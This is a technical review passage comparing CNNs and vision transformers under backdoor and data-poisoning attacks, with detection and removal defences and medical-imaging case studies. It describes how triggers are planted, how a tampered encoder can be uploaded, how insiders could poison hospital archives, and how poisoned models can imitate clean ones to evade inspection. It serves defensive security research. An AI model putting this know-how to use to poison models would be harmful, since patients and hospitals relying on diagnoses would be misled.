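$$F_d(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big\{f(x) \ne f(R_d^{(i)}(x))\big\}, \qquad F_s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big\{f(x) \ne f(R_s^{(i)}(x))\big\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of trials, $f$ gives the predicted class, $R_d^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th random removal and $R_s^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th random shuffle. The bold 1 is 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 otherwise. The defender sets the thresholds using fewer than 1,000 clean images and flags a new image if its $F_d$ is above the 90th percentile of the clean images' values or its $F_s$ is below the 10th percentile of theirs.

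Doan and colleagues report that, for BadNets, this detects over 90% of triggered images in ViTs and over 88% in CNNs, and falsely flags under 3% of clean images in ViTs and over 10% in CNNs. Their detailed results are less clear-cut. Each cell below gives the percentage of triggered images detected, then the percentage of clean images falsely flagged. ReFool is the trigger that imitates a reflection in glass.

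| Trigger | Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 90 / 1 | 92 / 4 | 88 / 37 | 89 / 11 | 90 / 12 |
| BadNets | GTSRB | 95 / 1 | 94 / 2 | 20 / 19 | 94 / 10 | 94 / 7 |
| BadNets | TinyImageNet | 96 / 35 | 96 / 35 | 81 / 79 | 99 / 44 | 99 / 57 |
| ReFool | CIFAR-10 | 90 / 17 | 67 / 19 | 18 / 17 | 49 / 11 | 79 / 33 |
| ReFool | GTSRB | 84 / 4 | 84 / 6 | 80 / 2 | 80 / 3 | 83 / 8 |
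| ReFool | TinyImageNet | 91 / 12 | 85 / 15 | 70 / 3 | 12 / 4 | 5 / 1 |

On TinyImageNet, screening for BadNets flagged about 35% of clean images in both ViTs. On GTSRB, it flagged only 20% of triggered images in VGG11 and about the same share of clean ones, so it did no better than guessing. The high false-alarm rates are also hard to explain, because each threshold should flag at most about a tenth of clean images, and the two together at most about a fifth, if the clean images used to set them resemble those in the test.

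Both ViTs had fewer false alarms against BadNets than all three CNNs on every dataset. Their advantage against ReFool depended on the dataset. ResNet18 and BiT missed most triggered images on TinyImageNet, but all five models performed about equally well on GTSRB.

False alarms matter because triggered images are likely to be rare. If 10 of 10,000 images carry a trigger, a detector with the error rates measured for the ViT on GTSRB would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 120 clean images. With the TinyImageNet rates, it would flag about 3,500 clean images, too many to check by hand.

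PatchDrop raises fewer false alarms with the ViT than with the CNNs because the ViT tolerates missing squares. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the ViT's clean accuracy fell only slightly even when PatchDrop removed almost half of the image, while the CNNs' accuracy fell much more. When a CNN's prediction changes, the missing square may have held either a trigger or part of the object being classified.

Training might give a CNN the same tolerance. CutMix closed a similar gap in Bai and colleagues' tests with pasted patches, but Doan and colleagues didn't test whether CutMix also reduces a CNN's false alarms.

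The same method can clean a training set. Doan and colleagues trained each model for 50 epochs on poisoned data, removed the images that the model flagged and trained again. For patch triggers, the ASR fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet for both ViTs and for BiT. These figures match the target class's share of the test images, so the backdoor was probably gone. ResNet18's ASR on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher, at 15.8%.

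Filtering can protect a CNN about as well as a ViT, but it discards more of the CNN's clean training images. On TinyImageNet, losing many clean images lowered BiT's clean accuracy from 80.99% to 72.34%, while the ViT's fell only from 86.46% to 85.57%.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes the parts of a trained model that carry the backdoor. In a CNN, the natural unit to delete is a filter, because deleting one removes one feature map. Fine-pruning deletes the units that respond least to clean images, because some of them may respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) changes the weights slightly and deletes the units most sensitive to the change, since units linked to a backdoor tend to be more sensitive.

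Wu and colleagues note that ANP and two other pruning methods rely on information from batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature map using statistics from many images. ViTs normally use layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector separately and stores no such statistics. ConvNeXt also uses layer normalisation, so the obstacle to using these pruning methods isn't specific to self-attention.

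A defender who wants to prune a ViT therefore has to choose another unit, such as an attention head, a neuron in one of the small two-layer networks or a single dimension of the token vectors. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) prunes token-vector dimensions, on the hypothesis that certain dimensions in each layer encode the backdoor. The researchers tested this on ViT-B/16 models trained on GTSRB with 10% poison from three attacks. They call the results promising but preliminary, and suggest the query, key and value matrices as other places to prune.

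The choice of unit could explain some of the defenses' failures. In *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), pruning the layer that turns image patches into vectors lowered a ViT's clean accuracy faster than it lowered the attack success rate, and trigger reconstruction missed the backdoor.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction searches for the attacker's pattern without access to any triggered image. For each class $t$, a method such as Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that together turn clean images into that class:

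$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f_\theta(x\circ(1-m)+\Delta\circ m),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term rewards success and the second penalises large masks, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. If changing the model's prediction to most classes takes 400 altered pixels but changing it to "normal" takes only 20, then "normal" is probably the attacker's class. The defender can add the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keep their correct labels and fine-tune the model on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

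Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that makes the model predict a chosen class. It needs only the gradient with respect to the pixels, so it runs on a ViT unchanged. In both CNNs and ViTs, it can miss a blended trigger, because it assumes the trigger is small and a blended trigger covers the whole image. It can also raise false alarms, because unpoisoned models contain small patterns that act as triggers too, as Tao and colleagues found.

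### Looking for outliers in the features

Another group of defences examines the training images through the model's internal features. These usually come from the last layer before the classifier in a CNN, while the natural choice in a ViT is the class token's final vector. Activation clustering splits each class's features into groups and treats an unusual group as suspect. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Both methods are meant to expose poisoned images, such as pneumonia X-rays labelled "normal".

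Neither worked well in BackdoorBench. Wu and colleagues call both quite ineffective on all four datasets and unsuitable for further use.

Pretraining may affect outlier searches more than architecture does. Zhu and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 models on a CIFAR-10 dataset poisoned with BadNets. The poisoned images formed a fairly separate cluster in the model pretrained on ImageNet, but mixed with the clean images in the model trained from scratch. ViTs usually start from pretrained weights, which alone could make an outlier search look more effective on them.

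### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning on clean images is the simplest repair and can be applied to a ViT unchanged. Whether it removes a backdoor depends partly on the model's loss on those images before fine-tuning. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CNNs on a small clean set, the repair often worked less well with 5% of the training data poisoned than with 10%. The model poisoned at 5% already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so its loss was low and fine-tuning changed its weights little. The model poisoned at 10% classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it more.

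By the same logic, a well-pretrained ViT that already fits the clean images almost perfectly might keep its backdoor through fine-tuning, but Wu and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover that case.

### How the older defences score on a ViT

On CNNs, these defences reduce most backdoors but don't reliably remove them. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, which used PreAct-ResNet18 with a 5% poisoning rate, most defences removed BadNets easily, but Blended was hard to remove on all four datasets. ANP worked well on three of the datasets but much less well on TinyImageNet. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of ten attacks on a small residual CNN, fine-pruning lowered the average ASR from 93.21% to 20.81% and reduced clean accuracy by about four points.

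*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* cites BackdoorBench's CIFAR-100 results as evidence that defences which work well on convolutional models lose much of their effectiveness on ViTs. Wu and colleagues found on a CNN that the performance of some defences, especially pruning, depends strongly on their settings. Settings that suit a CNN may therefore be wrong for a ViT, so the weaker results on ViTs don't necessarily mean that their backdoors are harder to remove.

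In a recent defence meant for both architectures, Zhu and colleagues use the side branch from their earlier experiment as a decoy for the trigger. They train the decoy and the main network together, with penalties that push their features and predictions apart, so that the decoy learns the trigger and the main network learns the ordinary classes. They discard the decoy after training. The method needs no clean images.

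On the small CNN, using all the penalties cut the main network's average attack success rate over five attacks from 90.79% to 0.48%. The method also gives more weight to whichever branch is less certain about an image, which lets the main network learn ordinary images that the decoy learned first. With fixed equal weights, clean accuracy under BadNets was 82.22% instead of about 90%.

Zhu and colleagues also designed a decoy for ViTs and report that the method generalises across architectures. If so, older defences may score low on ViTs as much because of how they were designed as because of self-attention.

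### Comparing a model's outputs with known models

A defender can also check for a backdoor without examining the model's internals. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes an inspector who orders a model from a training company and wants to know whether the company has planted a backdoor. The inspector supplies the training data and knows the architecture and training recipe.

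In this study, the company creates backdoors without a trigger pattern by adding an unrelated kind of image to one class, for example by labelling pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse". The model still classifies horses correctly, but it also classifies pears as "horse".

The inspector first trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models as a reference pool. To compare two models, the inspector runs both on the same images. For each image, the distance between their class scores $z^1$ and $z^2$, before the softmax, is

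$$1 - \frac{z^1 \cdot z^2}{\|z^1\|\,\|z^2\|}$$

which is zero when the two sets of scores are proportional. The standard deviation of these distances over all the images is the distance between the models. A new model's suspicion score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool, and the inspector flags it if the score exceeds a threshold set on the pool.

Berta and colleagues measured detection performance with Youden's $J$, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1. They compared each of 28 models with the other 27 on CIFAR-10's ordinary test images.

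| Architecture | Average clean accuracy | $J$ | Models classified correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 94% | 0.86 | 26 of 28 |
| WideResNet | 96% | 1.00 | 28 of 28 |
| ConvNeXt | 90% | 0.86 | 26 of 28 |
| ViT | 82% | 1.00 | 28 of 28 |

The method separated clean from poisoned models perfectly for one CNN and for the ViT, so its accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the architecture family. The difference between a $J$ of 1.00 and 0.86 is only two misclassified models. If two architectures were equally easy to check and produced two errors between them, both errors would fall on one particular architecture about 25% of the time. Even with a perfect score on 28 models, the true $J$ could be as low as 0.80, according to Berta and colleagues' 95% confidence limit.

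Trigger reconstruction did much worse on these backdoors. K-Arm, a newer method than Neural Cleanse, had a $J$ of 0.36 on the ordinary ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 and 0 on those for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. K-Arm searches for a small trigger, and these models have none.

Comparing outputs requires the complete clean dataset and the exact training recipe, so an inspector can't use this method to check a model that a company trained on private data. Berta and colleagues estimate that their best version, which uses adversarial training, takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model.

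Berta and colleagues also tested the case where a company knows the detection method and trains its poisoned model to imitate a clean one's outputs. In a mixed test of ResNet-18 models, 15 of the 25 poisoned ones were trained this way. Comparing outputs on ordinary test images, which had separated the ViTs perfectly, gave a $J$ of only 0.48. Using images designed to reveal a backdoor raised it to 0.72. They didn't repeat this test with ViTs.

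Attackers can weaken any of these defences if they know how it works, and Wu and colleagues report that new attacks soon evade each new defence. A ViT's advantage under heatmap blocking or PatchDrop therefore holds only for the kinds of trigger that researchers have tested.

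## Evidence from medical images

Most of the backdoor experiments described so far used photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. Medical images differ from photographs in ways that could make poisoning easier or harder, but researchers have measured only some of these effects.

### How medical images differ from photographs

A lesion may cover only a few pixels of a scan, whereas the subject of an ordinary photograph, such as a dog, often fills much of the image. If software shrinks a chest X-ray that shows a 40-centimetre width of the body to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers about 1.8 millimetres. A 10-millimetre lung nodule is then about 6 pixels wide, less than half the width of a 16-pixel vision-transformer token.

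Methods that remove small triggers can also remove lesions. CutMix may paste part of another image over a nodule, and a defence that blacks out the most influential region may hide it. Engineers may therefore have to use milder random changes on medical training images, which would leave more of the poison intact. This effect is plausible, but it is inferred from results on photographs.

Medical images also show standardised views because radiographers position patients in much the same way each time. An attacker can therefore predict which anatomy will surround a trigger and place it where it blends in. This makes the trigger harder for a radiologist to notice, but it may also make it harder for the model to learn.

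Many medical images contain marks that look like triggers even though nobody planted them. In *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) show example chest X-rays and endoscopy images that contain small, distinct blocks. They add that medical labels are often wrong, and suggest that many medical datasets are in effect already poisoned. They don't measure any effect on a model.

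A scanner's mark on an X-ray matters only if it helps predict the label. Suppose 20% of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia. If 20% of the X-rays marked by a portable scanner also show it, the mark doesn't help the model predict pneumonia. But if staff use the portable scanner mainly for very ill patients, that share may be 80%, and the model can learn to rely on the mark even though no attacker planted it. A tester searching for planted triggers may then find the scanner's mark instead.

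Positive cases are often scarce too, which makes backdoors harder to measure. If the attacker wants the model to miss a disease, the attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on test images that show the disease. With 30 such images and an ASR of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a comparison could easily miss a moderate difference between a CNN and a ViT.

### A few black pixels on a chest X-ray

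In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in DenseNet-121, a CNN in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases. An X-ray can show several diseases, so the model gives each disease a separate probability.

Nwadike and colleagues added a trigger, a black square between 1 and 4 pixels wide, to 40% of the training images and relabelled those images as showing only the attacker's chosen disease. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave an X-ray without that disease at least a 60% probability of showing it. A stricter version required at least 90%.

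The table shows accuracy on clean images as AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each value is the best over all epochs, averaged over four training runs.

| Trigger in training | ASR, 60% threshold | ASR, 90% threshold | AUROC on clean images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 57.4% | 26.8% | 0.846 |
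| 1 × 1 pixel | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.824 |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.824 |
| 3 × 3 pixels | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.851 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.850 |

On clean images, the AUROC of the poisoned models was within about 0.02 of the unpoisoned model's, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor. Occasional use of the backdoor after deployment would also be hard to notice, because the AUROC on the whole test set was still about 0.85 when 0.1% of the images carried the trigger. It fell to 0.76 when 10% did.

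Nwadike and colleagues reported the attack success rate (ASR) from the epoch where it was highest, which inflates the figures. In the top row, this gives an ASR of 57.4% at the looser threshold for a model that had never seen the trigger. Choosing the best epoch also makes the smallest triggers look more effective. In the worst epoch, the ASR was much lower for the 1-pixel and 2-by-2 triggers than for the larger ones, so the 100% figure for a single pixel depends on when training stops.

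Poisoned images also made up 40% of the training set. In a dataset of this size, that is probably tens of thousands of images, far more than one insider could easily alter. The experiment shows that a CNN can learn a tiny trigger on real X-rays, but not that a few poisoned X-rays are enough to teach it one.

Liu and colleagues found that a CNN trained on a fixed trigger stopped responding once the trigger moved a few pixels. Varying the trigger's position in the poisoned data can evidently overcome this. When Nwadike and colleagues placed the trigger at random positions during training, the best ASR at the 90% threshold was 99.1%, almost the same as with a fixed position.

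The second result is that adding the trigger to an example X-ray shifted the Grad-CAM heatmap from the lungs to the breastbone, where the trigger was. Heatmaps had failed to reveal triggers in CNNs with frozen encoders, but here the convolutional layers had trained on the visible trigger. One example can't establish how often heatmaps reveal the trigger. Nwadike and colleagues also didn't test a ViT or a trigger placed where a radiologist would expect the heatmap to highlight.

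### A ResNet and a ViT poisoned on the same X-rays

In Khanal and colleagues' label-flipping tests on medical images, ViTs had no advantage over a CNN. Jin and colleagues compared the architectures directly for backdoor attacks by poisoning two versions of MedCLIP, a model that learns from chest X-rays and written reports. One version used a ResNet as its image encoder and the other used a ViT.

MedCLIP's training can amplify a wrong label. Ordinary contrastive learning matches each image with its own caption, but MedCLIP also matches an X-ray with reports on other patients who have the same diagnosis. If $l_i$ is the label vector of image $i$ and $m_j$ that of report $j$, their similarity is

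$$s_{ij} = \frac{l_i \cdot m_j}{\|l_i\|\,\|m_j\|}$$

and training draws the image towards each report with a weight proportional to $e^{s_{ij}}$.

Suppose a batch has 32 reports, 16 on patients with COVID and 16 on patients without it. A correctly labelled COVID X-ray has a similarity of 1 with the first group and 0 with the second, so $e/(e+1)$, or 73%, of the weight goes to the COVID reports. If an attacker changes the X-ray's label, that 73% goes to the other 16 reports instead, so one wrong label mismatches the image with 16 reports rather than one.

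Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained MedCLIP on data that included triggered X-rays with changed labels. They tested it on recognising COVID in COVIDX and pneumonia in RSNA. The patch trigger was a 32-by-32-pixel square covering about 2% of the image. It was white and near the bottom centre in COVIDX, and black and in the bottom-right corner in RSNA. The Fourier-based trigger mixed some of the frequency content of an unrelated photograph into the whole X-ray.

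The table shows the results when the attacker poisoned only the data, averaged over five runs. The poison rates and training lengths come from the paper's appendix.

| Dataset and trigger | Encoder | Poison rate | Training steps | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COVIDX, square | ResNet | 20% | 4,000 | 98.24% | 75.19% |
| COVIDX, square | ViT | 20% | 2,000 | 98.02% | 78.57% |
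| COVIDX, Fourier | ResNet | 5% | 500 | 90.95% | 73.70% |
| COVIDX, Fourier | ViT | 5% | 2,000 | 100.00% | 63.82% |
| RSNA, square | ResNet | 10% | 1,500 | 50.81% | 74.05% |
| RSNA, square | ViT | 5% | 1,000 | 34.38% | 75.89% |
| RSNA, Fourier | ResNet | 5% | 500 to 4,000 tried | 91.58% | 66.47% |
| RSNA, Fourier | ViT | 5% | 2,000 | 99.87% | 66.83% |

Both encoders learned backdoors from poisoned X-rays. The attack success rate on the ViT was at least 98% in three of the four tests, so its architecture gave no general protection.

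The table doesn't establish which encoder is more vulnerable, because the two rarely trained on the same number of poisoned images. With the square trigger on RSNA, the ResNet had the higher ASR, but it trained on three times as many poisoned images as the ViT (10% of 1,500 batches, against 5% of 1,000). With the Fourier trigger on COVIDX, the ViT had the higher ASR, but it trained on four times as many poisoned images as the ResNet. That difference could explain the higher ASR in both cases.

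The training lengths weakly suggest a difference between the architectures. Jin and colleagues first raised the poison rate until the attack worked well enough, then shortened training to find how few steps were enough. For the square on COVIDX, they settled on half as many steps for the ViT as for the ResNet. For the Fourier trigger, they settled on four times as many for the ViT. The Fourier result fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that ResNets learned a faint blended trigger more readily than ViTs did. But Jin and colleagues did not set a fixed ASR as the stopping point, so the number of steps is only a rough measure of how hard each trigger was to learn.

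The two lowest success rates, 34.38% and 50.81%, may not reflect a backdoor. RSNA has two classes, and both models were about 75% accurate on clean images. An unpoisoned model with that accuracy in each class would label about 25% of the other class's images as the attacker's class. If the test also included images that truly belong to the attacker's class, that share would rise to about 50%. The results tables include no unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much the trigger contributed to either rate. Jin and colleagues attribute the low rates to squares that blend into their surroundings.

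The Fourier backdoor might also have been noticeable in the ViT. On COVIDX, the ViT's clean accuracy was 63.82% with the Fourier trigger and 78.57% with the square trigger, a difference of almost 15 points. The ResNet's clean accuracy was only 1.5 points lower with the Fourier trigger.

The paper gives three different figures for the share of training images the attack needs to poison: 0.05% in the abstract, 0.5% in the results section and 5% in the conclusion. The appendix lists values from 0.05 to 0.2, and the published algorithm uses them as the probability of poisoning each image, so they mean 5% to 20%. The abstract's figure probably comes from misreading the proportion 0.05 as a percentage, which would understate the amount of poison by a factor of 100.

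### Poisoned medical encoders

Jin and colleagues also tested an attacker who tampers with MedCLIP itself. This attacker downloads the encoder and trains it further so that its features change for triggered images but not for clean ones, then fine-tunes it on poisoned data and uploads the result. This attack goes beyond data poisoning because the attacker controls the training, but a hospital that downloads the encoder faces the same problem.

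With the square trigger on COVIDX, the combined attack had an ASR of 99.49% on the ResNet and 99.39% on the ViT. The Fourier trigger worked at least 99% of the time on both encoders and both datasets. With the square trigger on RSNA, the ASR was lower, at 63.21% on the ResNet and 47.29% on the ViT. The two encoders again started from different amounts of poison.

Jin and colleagues consider this kind of tampering more likely than poisoning during pretraining, because large companies control that stage and use huge datasets. Once an encoder is public, anyone can modify it and share the new version. A hospital that picks the modified version has no obvious way to detect the change, since the encoder performs well on clean X-rays.

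Existing defences helped little in tests on the ResNet version. Distorting the X-rays before classification lowered the ASR only from 99.77% to 98.13%. Jin and colleagues also trained detectors to tell classifiers built on the clean encoder from those built on the altered one. The detectors averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. PatchGuard, a defence that masks suspicious features, reduced clean accuracy to 36.9%. The ViT version had no equivalent test, so these results can't show which encoder would be easier to check.

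### How poison could enter hospital data

The experiments assume that the attacker can alter training data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) considers who could do so in practice. Medical training data comes from hospitals, clinics, imaging centres and pathology laboratories. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators handle it as part of their jobs, so an attacker among them would not need to break into a computer system.

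An attacker could poison a model through the hospital's image archive. In a scenario by Abtahi and colleagues, a pneumonia model retrains regularly on images from the archive, and an insider gradually adds 250 to 300 poisoned ones. The model then misses pneumonia in one group of patients. Staff may mistake the attack for a familiar inequality in care.

Someone who can edit radiology reports could also change training labels without altering the images, because developers often use software to extract labels from the reports instead of having radiologists label each image again. This possibility follows from how developers build such datasets, but it is not a documented attack.

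Pooling data from many sites can make poisoned images harder to detect. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 institutions that contribute 20,000 images each. If one institution supplies 250 poisoned images, they make up 0.025% of the pooled million but 1.25% of that institution's contribution. A check at each site before pooling would therefore look for poisoned images at fifty times the concentration. Privacy law can also make it harder to trace suspicious patterns across patients and institutions after pooling.

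Abtahi and colleagues present eight hypothetical scenarios, which they call threat models rather than documented incidents. They base their estimated detection times, often 6 to 12 months or longer, on expert judgement. In one scenario, a vendor's poisoned encoder reaches 50 to 200 institutions. Jin and colleagues demonstrate that a medical encoder can carry a backdoor, but the number of institutions in this scenario is a projection.

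### A published ranking of CNNs and ViTs

Abtahi and colleagues also publish a table that seems to answer the question of architecture directly. For medical imaging, it gives these ranges:

| Architecture | Poisoned samples | Training images | Attack success | Source cited in the row |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| CNN (ResNet and DenseNet) | 100–500 | 10,000–1 million | 70–95% | BadNets |
| ViT | 200–400 | 100,000–1 million | 65–85% | *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) |

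The sources for the ViT and CNN rows are both too old to include a ViT, so neither can compare the two architectures or support the conclusion that ViTs are somewhat harder to poison. The source for the ViT row appeared two years before ViTs did, and the CNN row relies on a later journal version of the 2017 work that introduced BadNets.

A note under the table points to ten more references in a supplement without linking any of them to a particular row. Some may contain relevant experiments, but a reader can't tell which study produced the 65% or the 85%, or whether any study tested a CNN and a ViT under the same conditions.

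The ranges would be weak evidence even with good sources. They overlap from 70% to 85%, and the rows differ in the number of poisoned images and the size of the training set. Several direct measurements also fall outside the published range for ViTs. Doan and colleagues' lowest ASR for any transformer was 95.62%, and three of the four results for Jin and colleagues' ViT are above 98%. ASR depends so much on the trigger and the amount of poison that a single range for an architecture means little.

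The comparison therefore can't reliably rank CNNs and ViTs. The paper's claim that the number of poisoned samples matters, rather than their share, is also less certain for images than for language models.

### Robust pathology models that nobody poisoned

A much stronger experiment also favours ViTs, but it tests a different attack. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet50 and a ViT to recognise three types of kidney cancer on microscope slides from 897 patients in a public collection. They tested the models on slides from 249 patients at a hospital in Aachen, then made tiny changes to these test images, calculated to mislead each trained model.

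The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five repetitions. The two right-hand columns are for models trained on images altered in the same way.

| Strength of attack | ResNet50 | ViT | ResNet50, adversarially trained | ViT, adversarially trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| Low | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.932 |
| Medium | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.922 |
| High | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.932 | 0.906 |

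After ordinary training, the ViT was clearly more robust. The same was true for two types of stomach cancer, where the strongest attack reduced the ResNet's AUROC from 0.782 to zero. To check whether the ViT's greater size or pretraining was responsible, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested BiT, a larger ResNet with more pretraining. BiT was also far more vulnerable than the ViT.

The abstract's claim that ViTs are "orders of magnitude" more robust is too strong. In the main comparison, the weaker attacks fooled the ResNet up to about ten times as often as the ViT, and the gap was smaller at higher strengths. Adversarial training largely removed the difference. On kidney cancer, the adversarially trained ResNet had a slightly higher AUROC than the ViT at every attack strength, but on stomach cancer the ViT had the higher AUROC at medium and high strength.

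None of these experiments measures poisoning, because every model learned from untampered slides with correct labels. The only altered images in training were those the researchers added for adversarial training, as a defence.

The proposed explanation for the ViT's robustness doesn't carry over to poisoning either. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found smaller gradients in the ViT, so its errors changed less when they altered an image slightly. A backdoor forms through a different gradient, the one with respect to the model's parameters. The researchers recommend ViTs for pathology because of their inherent protection against altered inputs, but a hospital should not take that as protection against altered training data.

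A pathology slide is too large for a network to process whole, so Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues cut each slide into tiles, chose 100 at random and gave each one the slide's label. In such a system, an attacker who changes one slide's label mislabels up to 100 training images. A comparison of architectures should therefore report the number of poisoned slides as well as tiles.

### Training shared between hospitals

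Hospitals can also train a model together without pooling their images, which is called federated learning. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own images and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server combines them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_i \gamma_i\,\Delta\theta_i$$

Here $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change from hospital $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is its weight, often its share of the training images. With ten hospitals of equal size, each weight is 0.1. If two compromised hospitals push a parameter in the same direction, their combined effect is a fifth of what it would be if all ten did so. The other eight have no triggered images, so little in their training would push the parameter back.

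The central server doesn't receive the images, which protects patients' privacy but prevents a central check for triggers and wrong labels. The server can examine only the parameter changes, which also vary for harmless reasons, such as differences in scanners and patients.

*Multi-Patch Grid Attack*, a preprint by Sudheer, Deepak and colleagues, simulated this arrangement with ten hospitals, two of them compromised. The data were 3,064 brain MRI images of three tumour types, with each image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and the model was a small ViT with about 850,000 parameters. The compromised hospitals poisoned 15% of their images, using a trigger spread over several tokens. If the ten hospitals held equal shares of the training set, that would be about 74 images, or 3% of the set.

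The final model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.13%. A model trained without poison assigned 27.41% of triggered images to the attacker's class, so most of the ASR was due to the backdoor. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 86.30% to 86.13%. On a second set of brain scans with four classes, the ASR was 95.00%.

The ASR was 53% when one of the ten hospitals was compromised and 95.5% when two were. The backdoor also persisted after the attack ended. After 25 rounds that included the compromised hospitals, the ASR was 95.5%, and after another 15 rounds with only honest ones it was still 87%.

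A plain BadNets trigger had an ASR of 21% on the same ViT, which is no better than guessing among three classes. Sudheer and colleagues argue that the trigger failed because it didn't line up with the ViT's tokens. Alignment probably isn't the whole explanation, since the misaligned square in Yuan and colleagues' tests still worked more than 90% of the time. The trigger could also have failed because there was little poison or because the honest hospitals diluted it.

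The exact figures are not very reliable. Without any defence, the ASR ranges from 94% to 100% across tables for what appears to be the same setting. With the trimmed mean defence, it is 71% in one table and 99% in another. The tests show that a federated ViT can learn a backdoor from medical images, but they compare triggers and defences rather than architectures.

*Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares architectures, though not on medical images. The experiments used half of CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, divided among 100 simulated participants. The trigger is a fractal pattern, which repeats at several scales and so contains many image frequencies.

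On CIFAR-10, this trigger needed a poison rate of about 5% to reach an ASR of 85% on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and about 12% on ViT-Base. At a poison rate of 10%, the ASR on ViT-Base was 76%, well below the ASR on either CNN. The models ranked similarly on the ImageNet subset. Measuring the amount of poison needed also avoids the ceiling effect.

However, VGG-16 also needed much more poison than the other two CNNs, so the result doesn't show a general difference between CNNs and ViTs. Like Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcut connections, which VGG lacks. Shortcut connections can't fully explain the ViT's result, because the ViT has them too. All the models were also trained with SGD and a high initial learning rate, which suits CNNs better than ViTs.

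The fractal trigger works better on some networks than others. Wang and colleagues score each network by dividing its response to the fractal pattern by its response to an ordinary trigger, and this score had a correlation of 0.91 with the ASR on CIFAR-10. A low score for the ViT means that the fractal pattern has less of an advantage over an ordinary trigger on that network. It does not mean that the ViT resists ordinary triggers. The attack also uses the score to choose which participants to compromise, so it was designed around the networks on which it did best.

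The paper's conclusion also doesn't match its experiments. It describes an attack with a different trigger and a success rate of 94.5% on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate below 5%. Until someone repeats the comparison, ideally with an ordinary trigger on medical images, the ViT's need for more poisoned data is weak evidence that ViTs are safer in federated learning.

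## Using architecture in the security assessment of a medical imaging model

A hospital can't determine from published experiments whether a CNN or a ViT would be safer on its own X-rays, so it has to test the models it might use. Suppose it wants a model to label each chest X-ray "urgent" or "routine" so that radiologists can read the urgent ones first. The candidates are a DenseNet-121 and a ViT, and on clean images each labels 90% of pneumonias urgent and 90% of the other X-rays routine. The hospital has 40,000 labelled X-rays for training and takes 200 new ones a day.

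The hospital starts the assessment by identifying who could tamper with the model, since their access determines which attacks are worth testing. It then decides which errors matter most, runs poisoning tests, checks its defences and plans what to monitor after release.

### Who can alter images, labels or starting weights

The hospital lists everyone who can change something the model learns from, and notes what each of them can change.

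| What the person can change | Attack this allows | Test it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, or the reports that supply them | Label flipping, across the dataset or in one patient group | Missed disease in each group after relabelling |
| Images | Clean-label poisoning | Poison calculated separately for each candidate |
| Images and labels | Backdoor with relabelled images | ASR for several kinds of trigger |
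| The pretrained encoder | Backdoor inherited by the new model | Comparison with a model built on a second encoder |

These categories overlap. Someone who can edit labels but not pixels could still create a backdoor if some X-rays already share a mark, such as one left by a portable scanner. The list should also include staff who handle new images, since they could add a trigger after the model is released.

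Next, the hospital estimates how many images each person could alter before a colleague or an automatic check noticed. If the highest estimate is 300, or 0.75% of the training set, the tests should use 300 poisoned images. Testing with 4,000 because a paper used a 10% poison rate would reveal little about an attacker who can alter only 300.

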